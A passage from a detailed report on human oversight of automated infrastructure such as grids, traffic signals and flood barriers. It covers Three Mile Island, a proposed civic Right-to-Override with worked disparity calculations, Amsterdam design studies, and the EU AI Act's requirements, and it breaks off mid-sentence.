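Explanations don't necessarily help. In a 2021 experiment also described in the briefing, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, perhaps because a plausible reason discourages further checking.

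Both experiments gave people separate cases to judge, while someone in a control room follows one system as it changes, so the effect may be much larger or smaller there. Automation bias also can't explain why the operators at Three Mile Island turned down the emergency cooling. They trusted an indicator light and a water level reading but overruled the automatic pumps. Telling them to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped, because they needed to know which readings and systems to trust.

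#### Too many alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed. The President's Commission found that the plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem.

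Each of those alarms may have seemed sensible on its own. An engineer who adds one has little reason to count the others, and could be blamed after an accident for leaving one out. Somebody has to consider the whole set and decide which alarms an operator should see in the first minute, which in the next ten minutes, and which only on request.

#### Lack of authority

Some people notice an error but don't correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

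Organisations can also influence the decision without forbidding anything. The briefing summarises a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which involved experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI not designed to do so, and some received no recommendations. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

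This result matters for the junction outside the old people's home. If the city judges its traffic engineers by the length of car queues, an engineer who overrides the controller to help pedestrians makes her own performance look worse. She may therefore do nothing, even if she knows the residents are waiting too long.

### Control rooms for grids, railways and air traffic

Operators of electricity grids, railways and airspace are considering AI assistants for their control rooms. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) compared how people make decisions in all three sectors. They worked with the French and Dutch grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and NAV Portugal, which manages air traffic.

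Grid engineers still do much of this work by hand. When a line may become overloaded, they think of possible solutions and test them in a simulation. They might change how the grid is connected, ask power stations to produce more or less, or use batteries. Every option has what Mussi and colleagues call a "last time to decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect.

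Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, so the engineer has eight minutes to decide. If an assistant takes two minutes to suggest a change and she needs five to simulate it, she has one minute left. If she had a second suggestion to check, she would either miss the deadline or have to accept one of them untested. An assistant that produces ten good options may therefore leave her with less real choice than one that produces two.

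The railways are exploring two arrangements. In one, an AI detects delays, revises the timetable and carries out the changes, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, people and the AI both propose solutions and check each other's. The first is faster, but it gives supervisors the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought impossible. The second takes more of dispatchers' time, but it maintains their skills because they keep solving problems themselves.

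Air traffic control supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace into smaller sectors or merge it with another, based on traffic and available staff. They collect this information from several platforms. An AI could predict when a change will be needed and either recommend it or make it. The prediction might be equally good in both cases, but the supervisor keeps making the decision only if the AI just recommends the change.

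Mussi and colleagues favour systems in which people and AI learn from each other and automation preserves human skills, but they acknowledge that real examples are still limited. EDPS cites a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors that combining people and machines may produce "the worst of both worlds", for instance when a slow human holds up a fast algorithm without improving its decisions.

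### Oversight as an excuse

If people are poor monitors, requiring human oversight may improve a system's reputation more than its safety. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

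EDPS adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they expect people to find its defects. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting on its own when their operators rely heavily on its suggestions.

Green writes about government decisions, but his concern also applies to the Maeslant barrier. Analysts give credit for human intervention when they calculate whether the barrier meets a legal standard. If they give too much credit, the barrier could meet the standard on paper without being safe enough. Rijkswaterstaat's own 2022 statutory assessment, which Waasdorp quotes, says that outsiders can't verify the reliability analysis because its assumptions, data and methods are not transparent.

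This doesn't mean the barrier would be safer without its crew, who may correct some failures even if nobody knows how many. Green's argument is about what an organisation may claim about human oversight before testing it. Rijkswaterstaat could keep the crew but assume in the calculation that they correct no failures until it has evidence that they do, though it might then have to pay for better equipment to meet the standard.

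### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little power to prevent the failure. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, although the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish also argues that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute, which is the role they are given.

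Three Mile Island is one of her examples. Other investigations had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it attributed their actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It held the utility, its suppliers and the regulator responsible for these problems, and considered an accident like this one "eventually inevitable" given so many deficiencies.

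After the incident at Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged his company to give operators clear instructions about emergency cooling. He wrote 13 months before the accident, but no new instructions followed. An official at the regulator and an engineer at another utility had also identified the danger, but none of the three warnings reached the operators who made the mistake.

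An operator can still deserve some of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention. If Uber had replaced only the driver, the next one would have had the same monotonous job and been just as tempted to look at a phone.

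Blaming the operator is rarely much use to the people a system harms. A resident who can't cross the road would learn from this who was on shift, but a remedy will usually have to come from the organisation that chose the system and decided how many people should monitor it.

### What helps people intervene well

The EDPS uses four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The operator must be able to intervene, have the information to judge the system, have real authority to override it, and intend to use that authority well. The evidence for particular measures comes largely from investigations of what was missing when things went wrong.

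Three Mile Island's operators trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the conditions they faced in March 1979. Their training didn't cover accidents in which two systems fail independently, because the licensing process only required companies to analyse single failures. The regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen so fast that equipment must respond automatically. Smaller leaks develop slowly enough for people to make a difference, but nobody had prepared the operators for them. A useful drill would therefore combine faults and include at least one misleading instrument.

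The reliability programme at the Maeslant barrier includes exercises, tests and exams, and the fault tree accounts for the staff's level of training. A water company could go further and have its engineers run a tank by hand for an hour every month, at a time of low demand. This would use some cheap electricity and add a little risk, but it would keep the engineers in practice.

**Time and staffing** limit what even a well-trained person can do. An engineer who supervises 60 junctions and divides her attention equally can give each one a minute an hour. She will notice a jam that lasts all afternoon but probably not a group of residents who miss two walk signals. At Three Mile Island, shift foremen had so much unrelated paperwork that they could not supervise properly. The EDPS recommends allowing more time for reviews that require harder judgements, since checking that a photograph shows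 a person driving is much quicker than deciding whether she has broken the law.

**Interfaces** can be improved fairly cheaply. The President's Commission was divided over whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but all its members agreed that a few inexpensive changes would have made the accident much easier to manage. Judging by the faults it found, these could include a light that shows the valve's real position, a way to silence minor alarms, and a display that warns when the cooling water is about to boil. EDPS also suggests showing how confident a system is in its output. That helps only if the confidence is justified, because a wrong output shown with high confidence could mislead an operator even more.

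**Protection for operators who intervene** has to cover overrides that turn out to be unnecessary. EDPS argues that operators can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. A utility could promise not to punish anyone for an override made in good faith, and review decisions not to override just as carefully. Otherwise, doing nothing will be safer for the operator's career. The promise shouldn't cover reckless overrides, and somebody other than the operator's manager may need to decide which ones were reckless.

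The same protection should cover people who report a problem before it causes harm. After an incident at Three Mile Island 2 in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, and the company changed nothing. The President's Commission found that the industry often raised and studied safety issues without resolving them. A deadline for answering each report, with reasons for any refusal, would have made it harder to leave issues unresolved. Such a deadline would also suit complaints from outside the control room.

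An operator can partly measure whether all this improves the balance between rescues and mistakes. Waasdorp recommends structured verification of human reliability, and drills are an obvious source of data. If a crew faces 40 simulated failures and rescues 34, the best estimate of r is 85 per cent, with a plausible range of about 71 to 93. Mistaken overrides are much harder to measure because they must be so rare. In the example where automation fails once in 100 emergencies, they have to be rarer than 1 in 198. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, a crew would have to go through about 600 simulated emergencies in which the automation works correctly, without overriding it once. One control room could hardly manage that many, but several operators with similar equipment could pool their results.

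## Can residents be given the power to pause a system?

An engineer who thinks a controller is doing harm can override it within minutes, but a resident has to persuade somebody else while the system keeps running. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that cities also let civic bodies pause automated systems that control electricity, heating in public buildings and traffic signals. Mushkani has so far tested the proposal only in simulations.

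### Three levels of override

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system itself | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | A designated city official | Unfairness, poor access or poor service beyond an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board with community representation | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

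At each level, the system moves to a tested fallback state. The operator must log and review a Level 1 stop, and a Level 3 hold requires public notice and a plan to reduce the harm.

The draft policy gives residents less power than its name suggests. Any resident may file a request, but only the official can order a municipal pause and only the board can order a hold. The official and the board must each cite a monitor (a running measurement of harm or service) that has crossed its threshold. An engineer can order a stop before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. A resident of the old people's home could ask for a pause at the junction, but she would get one only if the city measured how long pedestrians wait, which it didn't do on Mercer Street.

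The policy requires a public notice, a machine-readable log and a report for every override. It requires nothing when the official or the board turns a request down, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A city could leave requests unanswered for months and still publish complete statistics on the overrides it granted. Requiring an answer by a deadline, with reasons for any refusal, would close this gap, as it would for reports from control-room staff.

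### The disparity ratio and the gate

The monitors track four things: unfairness between groups, predicted hazards, loss of access for a group, and quality of service. Mushkani suggests example thresholds, such as one predicted hazard in 10,000 hours (about 14 months) or 30 minutes without access in a day, but wants each city to set its own. He measures unfairness by a disparity ratio:

D = (harm to the group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

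In load shedding, the harm is unserved energy (the electricity that customers wanted but didn't get), and the baseline is their demand. If a protected group loses 12 per cent of its demand and everyone else loses 10 per cent, D is 1.2, which is the example threshold. D would also be 1.2 if the losses were 60 and 50 per cent, because it compares the two groups' losses without measuring how large they are.

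A piece of software, the gate, sits between the controller and the equipment:

1. The controller proposes an action, and the gate calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its limit, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor has crossed its limit, the gate looks up which of the three levels applies.
4. It logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and starts the fallback for that level.
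5. It starts the timer for the pause and opens a review.

This procedure doesn't quite match the policy, which lets only the official or the board decide on Levels 2 and 3, whereas the gate starts the fallbacks for those levels by itself. A city could reconcile the two by letting the gate act at once and requiring a person to confirm the pause within hours. The gate, like the monitor at the water tank, would also need a rule for when to give control back.

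The period over which an operator measures D also matters. Suppose a city has 100 feeders of equal size, ten of which serve protected customers, and it disconnects ten at random every quarter of an hour. On average one protected feeder goes off, and D is 1. If two go off, the protected group loses 2 of its 10 feeders while everyone else loses 8 of 90, and D rises to 2.25. Two or more protected feeders go off in about 26 per cent of draws, so a gate that measured D separately for each quarter of an hour would keep pausing an even-handed system. The formula avoids this by using expected values, but an operator has to estimate those from real outages. Averaging over a whole day would remove most false alarms, but an unfair controller could then run for hours before the gate paused it.

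### Fallbacks and the audit

| Service | What the fallback does |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Rotates outages with a cap on disparity, spares clinics and lifts, and takes machine learning out of decisions about supply |
| Buildings | Keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24°C with adequate fresh air, and cancels the night-time reduction in heating while protected groups are inside |
| Traffic | Runs fixed timing with a walk signal in every cycle, keeps pedestrians on red for at most 60 seconds, and gives buses priority on chosen routes |

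Mushkani adds a Deliberative Audit Method, in which the city, the operator and community organisations settle the thresholds and fallbacks before anybody needs them. They first agree on roles and on the services that need protection, then work through scenarios using past data and maps. Next, the operator runs the controller in shadow mode, where it calculates actions without carrying them out. This tests the monitors and notifications, but can't show how drivers or pedestrians would react to the new signals. Community organisations and operators then rehearse an emergency in a tabletop exercise and agree on what counts as evidence. Finally, the city approves or rejects the launch and publishes its reasons. The worksheet for this stage allows for dissent and for approval that expires after a set time.

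After the launch, the city publishes the monitor readings in near real time and holds regular drills. Each incident leads to a review that looks for causes without blaming individuals, and a worksheet records the threshold crossed, the groups affected, the fixes and the languages of the public notice. The thresholds are in a configuration file under version control, so a reviewer can see when somebody raised one from 1.2 to 1.5. These measures do not compensate the people harmed.

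### Three simulations

The load-shedding simulation covers one day in 15-minute steps. A shortage forces power cuts on two groups of customers, a protected group with medical or accessibility needs and a general group. In the heating simulation, the heating in a community centre goes down at 8 p.m., although older people use the building until 10 p.m. The traffic simulation covers a grid of 16 junctions, and the fallback starts when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds or the buses become too irregular.

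| Simulation | Measure | Ordinary controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Unserved energy, protected group | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| | Unserved energy, general group | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Heating | Hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 |
| | Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
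| | Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| | Mean deviation from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

In the load-shedding case, the total cut is 76.51 MWh with or without the override, so every outage the protected group avoids falls on somebody else. The override more than doubles the general group's unserved energy. The figures imply that this group uses about three times as much electricity as the protected group, so equal treatment would have taken about 19 MWh from the protected group, but the fallback took only 14.22 MWh. The general group therefore lost a 45 per cent larger share of its demand than the protected group did, a ratio of 1.45 (the inverse of 0.69). If the city had designated the general group for protection, the fallback itself would have crossed the 1.2 threshold.

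There can be good reasons for this, since a home with a breathing machine needs power more than most. But the city would then be prioritizing medical need rather than sharing outages equally, and it should tell the general group so. To keep each group within 1.2 of the other, the city would have to cut between 16.5 and 21.7 MWh from the protected group.

The heating override uses an extra 77 kWh, an increase of about 1.1 per cent. This is a small increase for two hours of comfort, but the centre could get the same result by scheduling the heating to drop at 10 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. An override would be more useful on an evening when a group stays unexpectedly late.

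In the traffic case, pedestrians wait 48.2 seconds less on average and vehicles 6 seconds more. If each vehicle carries only a driver, total waiting time falls unless vehicles outnumber pedestrians by more than eight to one. However, the average pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds looks too long for this fallback. If the red signal lasts at most 60 seconds and people arrive at random, the average should be no more than 30 seconds. The simulation may add up waits at several crossings, or the fallback may run only part of the time.

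### What the simulations leave out

All the data are synthetic. The ordinary load-shedding controller minimises a weighted cost that disadvantages the protected group, so almost any fairness rule would improve on it. A comparison with a utility's existing rotation of outages would be a better test.

The simulations also do not model residents requesting a pause or a board considering their requests. Thresholds trigger the fallback in the load-shedding and traffic cases, and in the heating case staff tell the system that people are in the building. The results therefore support adding a fairness constraint to a controller, which an engineer could do without giving anyone a new right. They provide little evidence about how long a board would take to decide, or how often it would pause a system that was working well.

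Mushkani consulted a steering group of city staff and leaders of organisations for older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing. The group helped choose the monitors and fallbacks, tried out the escalation rules in tabletop exercises and reviewed the worksheets, but it didn't endorse any of the numerical thresholds.

A household in the general group that loses under the fallback could also file a request, arguing that its outages have more than doubled. The policy allows any resident to do this but has no rule for choosing between two groups that each have a case. A ratio isn't enough to decide between them, because somebody must first choose which group to designate and how much more it should be able to lose.

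### Where the mathematical guarantee fails

The paper offers one formal guarantee, a lemma about disparity while the fallback is running. It assumes that the fallback keeps D at or below the threshold at every step, and concludes that D for the whole period also stays at or below the threshold. This sounds obvious but is false when the two groups' demand changes at different times. Consider two hours of cuts:

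| | Protected demand | Protected cut | General demand | General cut | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 20 MWh | 12 MWh (60%) | 40 MWh | 20 MWh (50%) | 1.2 |
| Hour 2 | 10 MWh | 1.2 MWh (12%) | 80 MWh | 8 MWh (10%) | 1.2 |
| **Both hours** | **30 MWh** | **13.2 MWh (44%)** | **120 MWh** | **28 MWh (23.3%)** | **1.89** |

The fallback stays within the 1.2 limit in each hour, yet over both hours the protected group loses almost twice the share that the general group does. Two-thirds of the protected group's demand falls in the hour with severe cuts, compared with one-third of the general group's. The proof is wrong because it adds up the hourly ratios and uses the result as the ratio of the totals.

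The lemma does hold if the protected group's demand is always the same multiple, k, of the general group's. In each hour, the limit of 1.2 then means that

protected cut ≤ 1.2 × k × general cut.

Adding up the hours gives the same inequality for the total cuts. Total protected demand is also k times total general demand, so dividing by demand cancels k and leaves a cumulative ratio of at most 1.2. In the example, k falls from 0.5 in the first hour to 0.125 in the second. Real groups could easily differ like this, for instance if people with medical equipment use most of their power at night and businesses use most of theirs during the day.

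Monitoring the cumulative ratio would reveal the problem, but it might be too late to correct it. If the operator noticed after the first hour and made the general group bear all 9.2 MWh of cuts in the second, D would still be 1.64. To finish at 1.2 with the same total cuts in each hour, the operator would have had to take no more than about 9.5 MWh from the protected group in the first hour, instead of the 12 it took. It could have known this only from a forecast of demand. The simulated result is unaffected, because the ratio of 0.69 already covers the whole day, but a city shouldn't rely on the lemma to promise fairness over a long emergency.

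### Two design studies from Amsterdam

A right to pause also depends on people noticing harm and bothering to object. In *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) studied how drivers respond when an electric car charge point explains its decisions. Amsterdam had 452 stations that charged cars faster when solar power was plentiful and slower at peak times. With the city and several partners, the researchers built a full-size cardboard replica of a station with a tablet attached. The tablet listed the rules that set the charging speed, including priority for shared cars, and at the end showed a receipt of what had changed during the session.

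Nine drivers tried the system in two one-day rounds at a fast-charging site. Most found the explanations a burden because they just wanted to charge their cars. Several thought they could select the rules shown on the screen, and some lost interest when they learned they couldn't. "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" one asked. Many objected to the priority for shared cars, but hardly anyone minded that a computer made the decisions. Some planned to charge at different times to get faster charging or pay less.

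Most drivers said they would look for another charge point if they disagreed with a decision, and one said they would complain on Twitter. People who depend on a junction or a power line have more reason to object because they can't go elsewhere as easily. But the drivers' answers suggest that publishing the monitors, as the Right-to-Override requires, won't lead to many requests unless people can see what a request might achieve. The sample was tiny and well educated, and the drivers had to imagine using a slow city charger while they were at a fast one.

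To study camera cars from the city's perspective, Alfrink and colleagues made a video, just under two minutes long, about an imagined car that detects rubbish on the street. In the video, people feel watched, the system mistakes belongings for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on a response. The city then deletes personal data earlier, has a person check the images and retrains the model.

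The researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in Amsterdam, and identified 13 obstacles from the interviews. One, which the civil servants called reporting inequality, is that affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and so get better service. A system that responded to every complaint could widen that gap. Other obstacles concerned the city's own organisation. Departments pass complaints around without acting on them, and contracts with suppliers typically run for three years, during which the city may be unable to demand changes. A new council can change a policy without anybody updating the software that carries it out. One civil servant warned that staffing could also become a problem, because the people who handle freedom-of-information requests were already two years behind.

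Alfrink and colleagues used these interviews to identify five routes for contesting public AI. Residents can challenge a single decision, take part in developing the system, or take part in making the policy behind it. The other two routes bring patterns found across many complaints to the developers or to the politicians. A civic board would be well placed to watch for such patterns, which a resident with one bad experience can't see. The interviews included no residents, however, and more than half of the civil servants worked in innovation, so they knew pilot projects better than systems in daily use.

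### How institutions resist

An operator may not want to stop its system even when a board has good evidence. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* analyses 43 real disputes and finds six ways institutions respond to a challenge. Few of the cases concern infrastructure, so the last column below is speculation about how an operator might use the same methods against a civic board.

| Response | Example from the disputes | Against a board |
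|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | The operator blames its software supplier |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people whose home-care hours had risen, though nearly half had lost a substantial number | The operator publishes only a citywide average |
| Restricting challenges | São Paulo argued that data protection law didn't apply to facial recognition in its metro | The operator says that the board has no power over contractors |
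| Defending the system | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | The operator emphasises shorter car queues |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | The operator won't release the data behind a monitor |
| Conceding little, or late | Amazon continued a contested practice while appealing against a fine | The operator appeals until the thirty days are over |

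Electing a board's members does not guarantee openness. In a dispute over a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, non-disclosure agreements that the company required kept elected representatives from telling residents about the project. For a board to be useful, the city would have to rule out such agreements in its supplier contracts before any problems arise.

The Idaho dispute shows how long resistance can last. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care budgets the state had cut argued instead that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the system, but it had not fully done so by 2026, 14 years after the dispute began. A thirty-day hold is short by comparison, and an operator that expects to get its controller back afterwards has little reason to change it. The hold would put more pressure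 on the operator if it lasted until the board approved the plan to reduce the harm.

Four of the disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over exam grades in England. In each, people could see the harm and trace it to a particular institution, and that institution had a cheap alternative. The Right-to-Override could help create these conditions, since the monitors document harm and a tested fallback is an alternative that already works. São Paulo's authorities, by contrast, argued that abandoning their metro system would cost more than keeping it. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because all 43 cases attracted public attention and quieter disputes may have gone differently.

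### Who would sit on the board?

The Amsterdam civil servants doubted that volunteers could represent a city. Consultations tend to attract the same people, and those with technical or legal knowledge can dominate them. Participants represent only themselves and aren't legally accountable for what they decide. Amsterdam has paid some participants and gone to festivals and community centres to meet others. That may be enough for gathering opinions, but a board that can stop a city's traffic system for a month needs a stronger mandate.

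Community organisations could nominate the board's members, and the board might look like Mushkani's steering group. Older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing would then have representatives, but the general group in the load-shedding simulation would not, even though the fallback adds more than 35 MWh to its unserved energy. The city could fill some seats by lot from all its electricity customers, so that the people who would go without more electricity during a hold also have a vote.

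The elected council could also hold the power itself. Alfrink and colleagues argue that research on public AI has focused on direct participation and neglected representative democracy, and many of the civil servants wanted the council to debate decisions about AI. Councillors answer to everyone, including those who lose under a fallback. But a majority of voters may be happy with a system that keeps car queues short and makes a few dozen elderly pedestrians wait a long time, which is a reason to let a separate board decide first. The board could impose a short hold, and the council could decide whether to extend it.

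Board members will probably disagree, however the city chooses them. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two small studies in Montreal, with 12 and 28 participants, in which people assessed pictures of streets. They agreed more about features that were easy to see than about how inclusive a street was. Group discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but other disagreements remained. Deciding who should lose power is much harder than judging a picture, so a board can't count on consensus. It needs a voting rule, and it should publish the minority's reasons with the result.

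### Strategic use

People could also use an override for their own advantage, a risk that Mushkani acknowledges. A neighbourhood might ask for a hold on a new signal plan only because the plan sends more cars down its streets. The policy offers some protection because it requires measured evidence for a hold and fixes the fallback in advance, so nobody can request a fallback that suits them. But it doesn't prevent repeated holds, and twelve consecutive 30-day holds would keep a controller off for 360 days. One possible safeguard is to require a council vote for a second hold on the same grounds.

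Unequal reporting between districts calls for a different remedy: officials should treat each request as a reason to check the monitors, not as a vote. One request from a poor district then leads to the same check as fifty from a wealthy district, instead of being outweighed by them. The city should also look for harm in places that send no requests.

Operators can act strategically too, by changing how a group is defined. Suppose a group loses 20 per cent of its demand and everyone else loses 10 per cent, so that D is 2. The operator then widens the group to include customers whose total demand is five times the group's and who all lose 10 per cent. The group's average loss drops to 11.7 per cent and D to 1.17, just below the threshold, although nobody's outages have changed. The definition of a group therefore needs the same public approval as the threshold, and a board should be able to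 ask for the ratio to be recalculated using other definitions of the group.

### Expertise

Some of the Amsterdam civil servants thought that outside reviewers lacked technical knowledge. They mentioned a council of residents that had advised against using AI to assess benefit applications. Someone who had helped develop the proposal felt that the council hadn't fully understood it, despite considerable efforts to explain it. That may be true, but a developer whose proposal has just been rejected isn't the best judge of whether the critics misunderstood it or disagreed with it.

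Specialists also make mistakes. Another civil servant recalled colleagues calling a model 80 per cent accurate because it scored 0.8 on a measure of how well the areas it marks in an image overlap with the real objects. That score doesn't mean the model is right 80 per cent of the time. A board would need an adviser who can catch such errors and doesn't work for the operator.

Board members don't have to understand everything an engineer does, because engineers have already tested the fallback. The members mainly have to judge whether the harm is serious enough to justify using it. Residents know things about that harm that engineers don't, such as what it is like to stand at a kerb for almost two minutes in the rain.

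A fallback may be safe for an afternoon but not for a month. Fixed signal timing can become dangerous when roadworks change the traffic, and rotating outages are much harder on people in a heatwave. Mushkani's three levels don't specify whose decision stands if the engineer on duty thinks a board's hold has become unsafe. One solution would be to let the engineer switch the system to another tested fallback at any time, but require the board's consent before she returns it to the controller that caused the complaint.

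## What do laws and official guidance require?

The Right-to-Override is still a proposal. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, already applies to some systems that run traffic signals, water supplies and power grids. It will require that the operator's staff be able to stop these systems, but residents lack several rights that the Act gives people affected by other kinds of AI.

The Act assigns duties mainly to the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. At the junction outside the old people's home, the company that makes the signal controller would be the provider and the city would be the deployer. Most of their duties apply only if the system is "high-risk", a class that the Act allows under strict conditions. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital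 Omnibus on AI, which delayed these duties by fixed periods, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For infrastructure, they start on 2 December 2027.

Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A relay that disconnects a feeder at a frequency chosen by an engineer probably doesn't do this, and neither do devices like PG&E's fast-trip equipment. Some of the automatic systems that affect the most people may therefore fall outside the Act.

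### Who must be able to stop the system

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

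The words "safe state" matter for infrastructure. At the water tank, a safe state would have to be something like control by the simple backup controller, since halting the main one could leave the inlet valve open. The Act doesn't specify this. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and adds that providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could therefore comply in another way, and neither article mentions drills in which an operator switches to the fallback under realistic conditions.

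Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have competence, training, authority and support. This would rule out an arrangement like the one in Poland's employment offices, where some managers forbade advisers to change the algorithm's result. But Article 26 doesn't require evidence that the overseers make good decisions, so Green's doubts about human oversight apply here too.

Under the Act, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This gives a supplier a legal reason to keep some means of disabling equipment it has sold. The allegations about Polish trains show why a buyer would want to know exactly what those means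 are.

Deployers must also report serious incidents. For infrastructure, these include "a serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. If an AI controller had caused the Iberian blackout, its operator might have argued that the disruption was reversible because the power came back. Deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property count separately, but under that reading a long outage that caused none of them might not have to be reported.

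Providers and deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for many disputes. The inquiry into the Iberian blackout finished almost eleven months after the event, and Seattle adopted its new signal policy more than three and a half years after people began complaining about Mercer Street.

National authorities can demand these logs from the provider, along with the documentation needed to show that the system complies, but they must keep both confidential. This is what Gaikwad and colleagues call an agency duty, so the resident is not herself entitled to the information.

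### The rights that exclude infrastructure

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure (point 2). Several of the Act's protections apply to the other areas but not to critical infrastructure.

| Article | What it provides in other areas | What changes for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | A person can get an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her | She has no such right |
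| 27 | Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system | They don't have to |
| 49 | Providers, and deployers that are public authorities, register in an EU database | Registration is national |
| 26(11) | Deployers inform people about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions | Nothing, at least on paper |
| 85 | Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | Nothing |

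The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only to a person "subject to a decision" that the deployer took on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could meet these conditions. The pedestrian would struggle to meet them even without the exclusion, because nobody made a decision about her.

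The missing impact assessment may be a greater loss to her. Article 27 would have required the city to describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it would do if the harm occurred, including how people could complain. An official completing the assessment would probably have noticed an old people's home beside the junction. Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring the provider of any high-risk system to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to consider vulnerable groups. But the provider sells the same controller to many cities and may never have seen this junction.

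Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, the provider must still register that system in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure. An infrastructure system declared not high-risk could therefore appear in the EU database while a high-risk one appears only in a national register. It is unclear from the article whether the public can read the national registers.

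Article 26(11) may cover some infrastructure. It requires that people be told when they are subject to a system that makes decisions "related to natural persons". It is easy to argue that a controller makes such decisions if it chooses which individual households to disconnect. The argument is much weaker for a controller that gives everyone on a road the same green light.

The pedestrian's only remaining option is a complaint under Article 85. She doesn't have to show that the system made a decision about her, only that she has grounds to believe somebody has infringed the Act. The authority takes her complaint into account in its supervision, but the article gives her no right to a ruling or a remedy. She also has to identify a breach, and a 110-second wait isn't one. She would have to claim, for example, that nobody trained the staff who oversee the signals, and she is unlikely to know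 whether anyone did.

### When an infrastructure system is high-risk

The Commission published draft guidance on these questions on 19 May 2026. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

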